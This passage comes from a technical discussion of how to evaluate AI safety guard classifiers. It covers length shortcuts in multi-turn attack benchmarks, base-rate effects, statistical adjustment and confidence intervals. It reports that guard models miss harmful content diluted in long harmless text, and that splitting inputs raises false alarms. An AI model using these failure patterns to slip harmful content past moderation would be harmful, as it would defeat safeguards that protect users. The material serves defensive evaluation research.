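They then compared the same 750 attacks with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns. These chats came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The combined score's AUROC fell to 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, because the ordinary chats changed topic more than the attacks did. In a separate check, the threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn chats.

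### Matching conversations on their number of turns

To remove the shortcut, Mishra and colleagues created CRA-Bench, a set of 600 harmful and 600 harmless conversations, each with eight user turns. They generated both classes from templates and gave them similar topics. On this set, turn count alone has an AUROC of 0.5, and the combined score reaches only 0.598. On a larger version with more varied wording and five kinds of attack, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model scored 0.996 and the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 0.992.

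Conversations with equal turn counts can still differ in word count and in other ways that a classifier could use as shortcuts. One kind of attack in CRA-Bench gradually collects private details about a person. The harmful conversations name fictional people, while the harmless ones name historical figures such as Marie Curie. In the original version, drift had an AUROC of 0.000 on these conversations because every harmless one scored higher than every harmful one. Reversing the score would give a perfect 1.0, even though drift does not measure whether a disclosure invades anyone's privacy. The near-perfect results of the guard models may partly result from similar differences between the templates.

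Developers can also try to remove a length shortcut during training. Mishra and colleagues added a component that predicts the turn number from the internal state of their trained detector, and they adjusted the detector to make this prediction harder. The addition raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.993 on the original CRA-Bench but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.829 when they paraphrased the templates. All of these conversations have eight user turns, so neither comparison tests whether the method stops a detector from using differences in conversation length.

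They also built a test set from conversations that people wrote, combining the 750 CoSafe attacks with 222 ShareGPT chats, again with three user turns each. Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell to 0.695 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.741), while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. The drop suggests that the templated conversations were much easier for Llama Guard than real ones.

Qwen3Guard's result needs checking. Mishra and colleagues also report that it flags every ordinary chat at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. If so, at least a tenth of the attacks score no higher than the lowest-scoring ordinary chat. Even if those attacks tied with every ordinary chat, and each tie counted as half, AUROC could not exceed 0.95. The reported AUROC is higher, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

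The two classes in this test set still come from different sources. The attacks are prompts that people wrote to test a chatbot's safety. The chats come from ordinary use, and Mishra and colleagues removed any that contained unsafe keywords. A classifier could therefore separate the classes partly by vocabulary, subject or the style of the chatbot's replies. Both guard models received full transcripts, so their scores alone do not measure how much the earlier turns helped. A tester could measure this by running the models again on only the last message, but any advantage from the full transcript might come from clues to its source.

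Drawing both classes from one source would remove this problem, though it may bring back the difference in length. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found only 59 that, according to moderation labels, escalated towards harm. When they compared these with 59 matched harmless conversations from the same collection, length alone still distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. Matching on both source and length would require a much larger pool of harmful conversations. With smaller test sets, testers can at least report the AUROC of length alone, in both turns and words, next to the classifier's own score.

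## Comparing slices that contain different mixes of cases

A classifier can get different scores on two slices even if it treats the messages in both the same way. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever their length. Suppose also that 10% of the short messages are harmful, but only 1% of the long ones. In 1,000 short messages, it makes 80 correct flags and 45 false alarms. In 1,000 long ones, it makes 8 correct flags and about 50 false alarms.

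| Slice | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% |
| Long messages | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.24 | 94.9% |

The classifier's F1 score is three times as high on short messages as on long ones, but its accuracy is slightly higher on long messages. This is because the classifier gets 95% of harmless messages right but only 80% of harmful ones, and a larger share of the long messages are harmless.

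Context gain has the same problem. Suppose that adding context raised recall from 60% to 80% at both lengths and left the false-positive rate at 5%. Accuracy would rise by 2 points on short messages and 0.2 points on long ones, and F1 would rise by 0.13 and 0.05. A tester who compared these gains would conclude that context helps more on short messages, although recall rose by the same 20 points in each slice.

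Base rates in real data can differ a lot between slices. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million online comments, of which 8% were toxic. Among the comments that raters marked as referring to homosexuality, 28% were toxic. The classifier above would have a precision of 58% on all the comments and 86% on that slice.

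### Measures that do not depend on the base rate

Recall uses only harmful cases and the false-positive rate uses only harmless ones, so the balance between harmful and harmless cases does not affect either metric. It does not affect AUROC either, because AUROC compares one harmful case with one harmless case at a time.

Comparing these measures across slices still requires the harmful cases to be similar in both slices, and the harmless cases too. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this label shift, because only the proportions of the labels differ. Under label shift, any model that doesn't use group membership as an input has the same recall and false-positive rate in every group.

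Slices by length cannot fully meet this condition, because a classifier that reads a message also receives its length. The mix of harms may also differ between slices. If a classifier catches 95% of explicit threats and 40% of veiled ones at any length, its recall will be 84% in a slice where 80% of the threats are explicit and 56.5% in a slice where 30% are.

Unequal recall may not be a fault in the classifier. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model, whose score is the true probability of the label given its input, will generally perform better on some groups than on others. A three-word threat often contains less evidence than a long one, so even this model might miss more of the short threats.

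The classifier's scores should still mean the same thing at every length. About 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 should be harmful, in both the short slice and the long one. A tester can check a real classifier for this property, called calibration. The check is invalid if the tester chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages at each length, because that changes the share of messages scored at 0.7 that are harmful.

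### Using one threshold at every length

A classifier's scores may shift or spread out as messages get shorter. If they do, a single threshold will give different false-positive rates at different lengths. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this in detectors of AI-written text, which, like moderation classifiers, score each text and flag those above a threshold.

Each detector's score is roughly an average over the tokens in a passage. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 200, so more human-written passages will exceed the threshold by chance. If the mean score of human-written text does not change with length, a threshold set on passages of n₀ tokens has this false-positive rate on passages of n tokens:

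FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below v, and z is 1.645 for a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written passages. If that threshold is set using 200-token passages, the formula predicts a false-positive rate of 36% for ten-token passages.

Janga and Zhan tested this on passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. The table gives false-positive rates for two detectors, Binoculars and log-likelihood, with thresholds set at 200 tokens. Binoculars compares how predictable a passage is to two language models, and log-likelihood averages the log-probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the tokens.

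| Detector | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 6.8% | 16.7% | 29.4% |
| Log-likelihood | 5.8% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The mean Binoculars score of human-written text was the same at every length, but the scores spread out as passages got shorter, so the false-positive rate rose much as the formula predicts. The log-likelihood scores also spread out, but their mean fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at ten, which moved most human-written passages further below the threshold. The same choice of threshold therefore flagged far too many short passages with Binoculars and too few with log-likelihood.

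Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each length, using human-written passages of that length. The false-positive rate, averaged over 300 random splits of the data, was within 0.1 percentage points of 5% for every detector and length. The rate still differed greatly between sources. In one split, the log-likelihood threshold for 50 tokens flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia but only 0.8% of those from news articles.

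News articles supplied a third of the human-written passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of the articles were that long. This shift in sources may also explain some of the change in false-positive rates in the table above.

Moderation classifiers do not usually average a statistic over tokens, so the formula may not apply to them. A tester has to measure how their scores change with length. Adding context can also change the scores, so each cell of a two-by-two grid of length and access to context needs its own threshold. The tester can set each of the four thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on harmless cases outside the test set, then compare recall. Results at the threshold the platform uses are also worth reporting, because they describe what happens to its users.

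### AUROC within slices and across them

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, but combining slices can still change it. In this example, the classifier ranks messages perfectly at each length but gives short messages higher scores:

| Messages | Scores of harmful cases | Scores of harmless cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Long | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 |
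| All | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

All the errors occur in pairs of a harmful long message and a harmless short one. No single threshold can separate harmful from harmless messages here, but using a different threshold for each length would separate them perfectly.

Borkan and colleagues found this problem in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. They used template sentences whose toxicity did not depend on which identity term they contained. Among sentences with the word "homosexual", AUROC was 0.98. When they compared the harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, AUROC was 0.43, because the model often scored the harmless sentences higher. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, reached 0.91 on the same comparison.

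A similar comparison works for length. The tester calculates AUROC within each slice, for harmful short messages against harmless long ones, and for harmful long messages against harmless short ones. If adding context raises the overall AUROC but leaves both within-slice values unchanged, it has only made scores more comparable between the two lengths. That may help a platform that uses a single threshold, but the classifier has not become better at ranking messages of similar length.

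Combining slices can also raise AUROC if the slice with higher scores has a larger share of harmful cases, which is how turn count alone gave a perfect AUROC on CoSafe.

### Poly-Guard's higher scores on conversations

Comparisons between message formats can mislead for similar reasons. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on a benchmark of more than 100,000 cases based on written safety policies. Language models wrote unsafe examples that broke particular rules and matching safe examples that followed them. Some cases are single statements, questions or instructions, and others are conversations.

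Kang and colleagues compared the formats in two domains, code generation and cybersecurity, after excluding five models with F1 below 0.1. Of the other 14 models, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations in code generation and 13 did in cybersecurity. The average improvement was over 5%. They conclude that most guard models show "stronger contextual safety moderation" and attribute the improvement to the extra context in conversations.

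However, the two slices contain different cases, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of context. For the cases about insecure code, Kang and colleagues asked a model to write a function with a hidden flaw, along with an instruction that would lead another model to produce the same function. The instruction could not contain words that hinted at the flaw, such as "unsafe" or "weak". A guard model given only the instruction therefore has little evidence of the flaw, while a conversation presumably includes the flawed code as well. The guard model could do better on the conversation even if it ignored the instruction, because the code is more informative.

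The guard models may also simply flag conversations more often, which can raise F1 without improving judgement, as it did for Laya on HateXplain. Kang and colleagues built the benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 66.7%. No model scored above 64.0% on the code domain as a whole, so flagging more cases could have raised the scores. Kang and colleagues also calculated false-positive rates, and comparing these between the two formats would help test this explanation.

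Filtering can introduce other differences. For the finance domain, which was not part of this comparison, Kang and colleagues generated conversations by sending 7,060 requests to OpenAI's o4-mini. After excluding refusals, they had 5,794 conversations. If o4-mini tended to refuse the most obviously harmful requests, the remaining conversations would be harder to classify than the original requests.

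The conclusion about context could still be right. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on the model's responses in these conversations with and without the user's instruction would test it.

### Better in every slice but worse overall

Differences in the mix of cases can reverse which of two classifiers looks better. For example, a platform might run a classifier with context in its chat rooms, where most messages are short, and another without context in its forum, where most are long. The table shows how many messages each classifier labels correctly.

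| Classifier | Short messages | Long messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context, in chat rooms | 675 of 900 (75%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |
| Without context, in the forum | 70 of 100 (70%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |

The classifier with context is five points more accurate at each length. It is 11 points less accurate overall because most of its messages are short, and both classifiers are less accurate on short messages. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

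If two classifiers label the same messages, the one with higher accuracy in every slice also has higher accuracy overall, because each slice has the same weight for both. This may not be true of AUROC. The classifier in the earlier example has an AUROC of 1.0 in each slice but 0.75 overall. A classifier with 0.9 in each slice and the same distribution of scores at both lengths would have a higher overall AUROC.

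In this example, comparing results by length is fairer than comparing overall results, but it does not show that context caused the five-point advantage. Short messages in a chat room may differ from short messages in a forum, and the two classifiers may differ in other ways.

### Matching, reweighting and regression

If each message is run with and without context, the gain within a slice is measured on the same messages. But the gains of two slices can still differ because the slices contain different mixes of messages. Suppose context raises accuracy by ten points on messages about games and two points on messages about news, regardless of length. If 80% of short messages and 20% of long ones are about games, and the rest are about news, the gain is 8.4 points on short messages and 3.6 on long ones, a difference of 4.8 points that comes entirely from the mix of topics.

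A tester can remove the difference in mix by matching each short message with a long one on the same topic. With 1,000 messages in each slice, this would leave 200 pairs about games and 200 about news, and the gain from context would be six points at both lengths. But the tester has to discard the other 600 messages in each slice, and the results describe only the kinds of messages that occur at both lengths. Matching also assumes that length is the only difference between paired messages that affects the gain.

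Reweighting keeps all the messages. The tester calculates the gain for each topic within each slice, then averages these gains using the same topic shares for both slices:

adjusted gain(S) = sum over topics of (common share of the topic × gain on that topic in S)

When games and news are weighted equally, the adjusted gain is again six points at both lengths. Reweighting relies on the same assumption about unrecorded differences, and it requires every topic to appear in both slices. If the long slice had only five messages about games, those five would determine half of its adjusted gain. For F1, the tester should reweight the counts of correct flags, false alarms and missed cases before calculating the score. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting weighted estimates alongside the ordinary results by group, and explicitly stating the causal assumptions behind them.

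Regression is useful when there are too many traits to match or reweight. The basic model is

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × short + b₂ × context + b₃ × short × context

"Short" is 1 for short messages and 0 for long ones, and "context" is 1 if the classifier received the context and 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction, and its coefficient, b₃, is the difference in gains. In the grid from the previous section, b₃ is five points.

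To correct b₃, the tester needs to add both topic and an interaction between topic and context to this regression. The interaction lets the gain from context vary by topic. Adding topic alone will not correct b₃, because every message appears once with context and once without, so any effect of topic on accuracy that is the same in both runs cancels out. In the example with games and news, including the interaction would reduce b₃ from 4.8 to zero.

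The regression assumes that these terms describe the effects correctly, and which effect is larger can depend on the scale. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 96%, but the first multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 and the second by about 2.7. A logistic regression works with odds, so it could find a larger effect of context in the slice with the smaller gain in accuracy.

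Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied a model that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used regression to test whether clinical history and readmission rates explained differences in the model's performance between groups defined by race, age and gender. These factors did not fully explain the differences in accuracy and false-positive rates. They found no detectable differences in the share of readmissions that the model missed, but did not treat this as evidence of equal performance because the confidence intervals were so wide.

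Testers should not adjust for every trait they have recorded. The argument for slicing by length is that short messages depend on their context more often. If testers match short and long messages on whether the correct label depends on context, they may remove the effect they meant to measure. The comparison would then show only whether length still matters among messages that depend equally on context.

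None of these methods can correct for unrecorded differences between the cases. If the topic labels were missing in the example above, all three would leave the 4.8-point difference in place. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when a dataset does not represent the intended population, both ordinary comparisons between groups and tests that adjust for recorded traits may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about how the cases were selected.

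A tester can still estimate how strong an unrecorded trait would have to be. If the trait has the same effect on the gain at both lengths, it contributes

(share of short messages with the trait − share of long messages with it) × (gain with the trait − gain without it)

For topic, this is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 points. A trait 20 percentage points more common among short messages would have to change the gain by 25 points to explain the whole five-point difference in the previous section's grid.

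## Long inputs: separating diluted evidence from length itself

Matching and reweighting cannot separate causes that always change together. Suppose one 50-word threat appears in a 200-word conversation and another in a 10,000-word conversation. The first threat makes up 25% of its conversation and the second makes up 0.5%. Dilution is this fall in the harmful passage's share of the input as harmless text is added. The second threat will also tend to sit further from the beginning or end, and the classifier has to process 50 times as much text, perhaps more than it ever saw in training. If the classifier misses the second threat, any of these differences could be the reason. Testers cannot tell which by slicing ordinary data by length, so they have to construct the long inputs themselves.

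### Harmful samples in harmless filler

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short labelled samples (prompts and responses) from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one in text from English Wikipedia. The inputs had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, they discarded every passage that at least one of their guard models flagged. They placed samples at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Unsafe samples appeared in 17,600 inputs and safe ones in 12,800.

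As a control, they repeated each unsafe sample until it filled the input, which made the input just as long but harmful throughout. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting, for 15 configurations in all.

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sample in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Unsafe sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

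These averages appear to leave out the two lenient settings. With all 15 configurations, recall in filler falls from 73.1% to 23.0%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the fall and that length has a smaller effect of its own. The control supports this, but repeating the sample also puts harmful text at every position, so the 33-point difference between the two falls combines the effect of dilution with any effect of position. The 17.9-point fall does not isolate the effect of length either, because the repetition itself may cause errors. A 100-word sample appears about 330 times in the longest inputs.

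The models differed enormously. The table shows recall in harmless filler for six of them.

| Guard model | 256 words (%) | 4,096 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) | Unparseable outputs at 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 36.0 |
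| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 6.5 |

Chen and colleagues count an output as wrong if software cannot extract a verdict from it, so these unparseable outputs lower recall on unsafe samples. They do not explain WildGuard's collapse. Assuming they were equally common on safe and unsafe samples, WildGuard still gave a readable verdict of "safe" on about 60% of the unsafe ones. Under the same assumption, unparseable outputs could account for up to 6.5 of the 14.8 points that GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost. Testers should report these failures separately, because a platform could send content with an unreadable verdict to a person instead of letting it through.

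Some of the lost recall may come from a general fall in scores. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate also fell, from 7.9% on the shortest inputs to 1.8% on the longest. The model flagged both harmful and harmless inputs less often when they were long, so a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the missed cases. Comparing AUROC across lengths would help test this.

Recall also depends on the kind of filler. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues placed the same 800 samples in chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. As inputs grew longer than 256 words, average recall for six guard models fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese text. Recall was already 15 points lower in conversations than in code at 256 words, so tests of chat moderation should use chat as the filler.

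In the main test, Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the sample gave recall 1.7 to 4.5 points higher on average than random passages did. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to the risk. Related text may also make the model flag more inputs of every kind, and comparing how often it flags safe samples with each type of passage would show whether it does.

### Hiding the filler and changing attention

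Chen and colleagues then tested six of the guard models on unsafe inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding parts of each input. Recall was 47.8% with everything visible and 70.2% when the models could see only their instructions and the harmful sample. It fell to 24.0% when the harmful sample was hidden and the same amount of random filler was left visible, so shortening the input helped only when the harmful sample remained.

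The models flagged 24.0% of the inputs without being given the harmful sample, so some of the original 47.8% were probably not detections of that sample. The 47.8% is also higher than the main results for these models and lengths would suggest (about 40% at most), so it is safer to compare figures within this test than with the main results.

To explain the fall in recall, Chen and colleagues measured attention. Each attention head in a guard model assigns the input tokens weights that add up to 1, so extra text can draw weight away from the harmful passage. At the point where the models produce their verdict, the average weight on the harmful sample was 3.0 to 5.1 times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest. Because the inputs had grown 128-fold, the harmful sample still received more weight per token than the filler, but not enough to keep recall from falling. The gap between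 the models' internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. Neither change appeared when the harmful sample was repeated.

After adjusting for length, attention to the sample correlated with the score gap (0.65), and the gap correlated with recall (0.83), across 48 combinations of model and length. This is weak evidence of cause and effect. Each model supplies eight of the 48 points, so differences between the six models could produce much of the correlation. The score gap and recall are also linked almost by definition, because the verdict normally follows the higher score. Chen and colleagues say the correlations are consistent with a causal chain but do not prove one.

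Changing the attention directly gives better evidence. The researchers selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful sample. Multiplying the weight these heads gave the sample by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but the largest gain is less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. Either these heads explain only part of the loss, or strengthening them only partly reverses it.

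Longer inputs can also reduce accuracy when there is no distracting text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave language models the information needed for a task, then filler, then the question. In one version, they hid all the filler from a small Llama model, so only the distance between the information and the question changed. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. In another version, they put blank space before the information and kept the information next to the question, so the distance between them stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points.

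Du and colleagues tested models that are now old on mathematics, question answering and coding, and the larger commercial models generally lost less performance. Their percentages don't apply to moderation, but a moderation test could use the same input layouts to separate the effects of length and distance.

### Share and position at a fixed length

In the main LongGuard inputs, the harmful sample's share usually falls as length increases. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied share and length independently. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments, into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list, and the model had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated each combination of share and length 128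 times with different sentences.

Recall fell as the lists grew longer. Among lists of the same length, recall rose with the share of harmful sentences, so share affects recall independently of length. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. The fall in precision is less informative, because adding harmless sentences lowers the base rate. Changes in the base rate also affect their finding that macro-F1 is highest when about a quarter of the text is harmful.

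They also gave the models each sentence on its own. Llama 3's recall on the hate-speech dataset was then 89%, but it flagged 71% of the sentences when only 38% were hateful. In lists, it flagged a share closer to the true one, so some of the lower recall there reflects that it flagged sentences less indiscriminately. But the models often chose the wrong sentences even when they flagged about the right number.

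The two studies found different effects of position. For prompts, Chen and colleagues found higher recall when the harmful sample was at the very beginning or end. The advantage over middle positions grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words. For responses, the beginning was best. Ghorbanpour and Fraser generally found the beginning best and the end worst, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. They compared thirds of a 1,500-token list rather than exact endpoints, so the studies do not necessarily conflict. A tester should still vary the position at every length, because always putting the harmful passage first could hide most of the problem.

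Ghorbanpour and Fraser used three general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Their results may not hold for larger or newer models, or for models trained as guards.

A large loss of accuracy on long inputs is probably avoidable. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) inserted harmful content at different depths in conversations, incident reports and other documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Their guard model caught 96% of the unsafe cases with a false-positive rate of 1%, but it caught only 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first. They built both the model and the 282-case test, so the test may have favoured the model. They also pooled all lengths and positions, so the average could hide weak results at the longest lengths.

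### Splitting the input into segments

If dilution causes the loss, one remedy is to split a long input into segments, run the classifier on each and flag the input if it flags any segment. Chen and colleagues tried this with six guard models. For inputs of 32,768 words, splitting into 256-word segments raised average F1 from 40.2% to 78.1%. Splitting did not help for inputs of 256 words.

The gain comes with more false alarms, because each extra segment could trigger one. If each harmless segment had an independent 0.4% chance of being flagged, a harmless input of 128 segments would have a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. The table shows the measured false-positive rates for inputs of 32,768 words.

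| Words per segment | Number of segments | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 75.5% |
| 128 | 256 | 57.7% |
| 256 | 128 | 45.4% |
| 512 | 64 | 34.9% |

Ordinary text might produce even more false alarms, because this filler had already passed a screening by guard models. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by classifying the whole input first, splitting it only if it passes, and choosing the segment length to suit the input. Across all lengths, this raised F1 from 64.9% to 82.0% but also raised the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. For the longest inputs, the models processed nearly three times as many tokens.

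The method also raised average recall to 100% and 81% on two sets of long attacks. These sets contain no harmless inputs, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

Splitting has another drawback that LongGuard cannot measure, because each of its harmful samples is harmful on its own. Suppose a user writes that a court has ordered him to stay away from his ex, and 8,000 words later a friend replies, "Go to your ex's house tonight." The classifier can recognize the harm only if it sees both messages, and splitting separates them. Overlapping segments, which Kasundra and colleagues used for a classifier with a 512-token limit, keep nearby messages together but not distant ones. Running the whole input first helps only if the model can connect the two messages at that length.

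Compressing the conversation might avoid this. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained guard models on conversations rewritten as a single short message, such as a bulleted list. The best version caught 93.8% of attacks while cutting the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. Compression can bring distant messages side by side, but it helps only if it keeps the details that matter. Recall on attacks also doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the model would flag.

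### Finding harm and using context

The filler in LongGuard never changes the correct label, and neither do the surrounding sentences in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists. The ideal classifier for these tests would find the harmful passage and ignore everything else. A high score therefore shows that irrelevant text doesn't distract the classifier, but not that the classifier can use relevant context. A low score doesn't show that the classifier ignores context, since a model that misses a threat in 8,000 words of filler might still interpret a short exchange correctly.

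One design could measure both abilities by pairing the reply "Go to your ex's house tonight" with two versions of an earlier message. In one, a court has ordered the user to stay away from his ex, and in the other, the ex has asked him to collect his things. The classifier judges the whole conversation and has to flag the first version and pass the second, which it cannot do if it ignores the earlier message.

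For comparison, the tester puts a self-contained message in the same place as the earlier message, followed by a harmless reply. The self-contained message is either a threat to burn down the ex's house or a plan to visit with permission. The classifier now only has to find the threat. The table gives invented results for both tasks in three layouts, as the percentage of pairs with both verdicts correct.

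| Layout | Self-contained threat | Reply that depends on the earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier message, reply | 90 | 80 |
| 8,000 words of filler, earlier message, reply | 76 | 66 |
| Earlier message, 8,000 words of filler, reply | 75 | 30 |

Putting the filler first lowers accuracy by 14 points on both tasks, so this classifier has some general difficulty with long inputs. Putting it between the messages lowers accuracy by 15 points when the threat is self-contained but by 50 when the reply depends on the earlier message. The extra 35-point drop suggests that the classifier has trouble connecting distant messages. Testing only self-contained threats would not have revealed this.

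The tester can also try intermediate distances by moving some of the filler from between the messages to before them, which keeps the total length fixed. Running the same test on a classifier that splits its input would show how much splitting reduces accuracy. In the last layout, no segment would contain both messages, so the classifier should get almost no dependent pairs right.

The reply has to be worded so that it is clear what it refers to. After 8,000 words on other topics, a reader would probably take "Do it tonight" to refer to the latest one, so the correct label would change with the distance. The filler should be plausible conversation between the same participants. People should check the labels with the filler in place, at least on a sample.

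Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) introduces a benchmark that varies the position of relevant information separately from the distance between its pieces, but tests general language models on tasks other than moderation. CRA-Bench, from Mishra and colleagues, controls one measure of length by using only eight-turn conversations, but does not vary the distance between related turns.

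*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) prompts a language model to identify the earlier turns whose information a later harmful turn reuses or combines. A tester could use this prompt to find suitable cases in existing conversations, have people check the model's choices, and then insert different amounts of filler between the turns. When the harmful turn draws on several earlier ones, the tester would need to record the distance to each, because a classifier may use the nearest one and still miss the one that makes the request dangerous.

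## Sampling error and the search through many slices

A test set is a sample of the messages a platform might receive, and another sample would give somewhat different results. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Slicing makes intervals wider because each slice holds only part of the sample.

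### The precision of a single slice

In the sample of 250 Wikipedia comments that Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled with and without context, the label changed for 13, or 5.2%. The most common interval for a share p of n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.4% to 8.0% here. It relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small counts. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

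[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) is 3.1% to 8.7%, so the true rate could be little more than half the reported figure or well above it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares several kinds of interval on simulated test sets whose true accuracy is known. With 100 questions, the normal-approximation intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95%. The normal approximation also gives an interval of zero width when the observed accuracy is 0% or 100%. If a classifier catches all 20 harmful messages in a slice, the normal-approximation interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

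For recall, n is only the number of harmful cases in the slice. A classifier that reproduced the out-of-context labels of the same 250 comments would have an accuracy of 94.8%, with an interval from 91.3% to 96.9%. Its recall would be 7 out of 16, or 44%, with an interval from 23% to 67%. Adding 10,000 harmless comments would make the accuracy interval much narrower but leave the recall interval unchanged.

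The Wilson formula does not apply to F1, because F1 is not a simple share of cases. Bowyer and colleagues recommend adding one to each of the four counts (correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct passes) and using the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The tester draws a few thousand random sets of four shares from this distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. Intervals from the bootstrap, which recalculates F1 on random resamples of the test cases, were too narrow for small test sets.

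### How much the 2020 null result can exclude

The shortage of harmful cases also limits the experiment in which Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no significant gain from adding the parent comment. Each test split held about 2,000 comments, only about 30 of them toxic. With so many harmless comments, AUROC is roughly the average, over the 30 toxic comments, of the share of harmless comments that score lower. If AUROC is near 0.80 and these shares have a standard deviation of about 0.27, which is plausible, the standard error is 0.27/√30, or about five points on the 0–100 scale. A 95% interval would then extend about ten points in each direction.

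The published figures agree fairly well with this estimate. Perspective's average AUROC over five splits has a reported standard error of 2.87 points, which implies a standard deviation of 2.87 × √5, or 6.4 points, across individual splits.

Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but by less than five separate test sets would, because all five splits came from the same 10,000 comments and any two test sets shared about a fifth of their comments. If the classifier isn't retrained between splits, averaging multiplies the standard error of a single split by about √((1 + 4 × 0.2)/5), or 0.6, which reduces it to about three points.

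The comparison was also paired, which makes it more precise. Perspective scored the same comments with and without the parent, so an unusually difficult set of toxic comments would tend to lower both results. If each AUROC has standard error s and the two have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2(1 − r)). Pavlopoulos and colleagues do not report r. If r was 0.8, the standard error of the difference was about 1.9 points, and the interval for Perspective's 2.6-point gain runs from about −1.1 to 6.3. If r was 0.5, the interval runs from −3.3 to 8.5.

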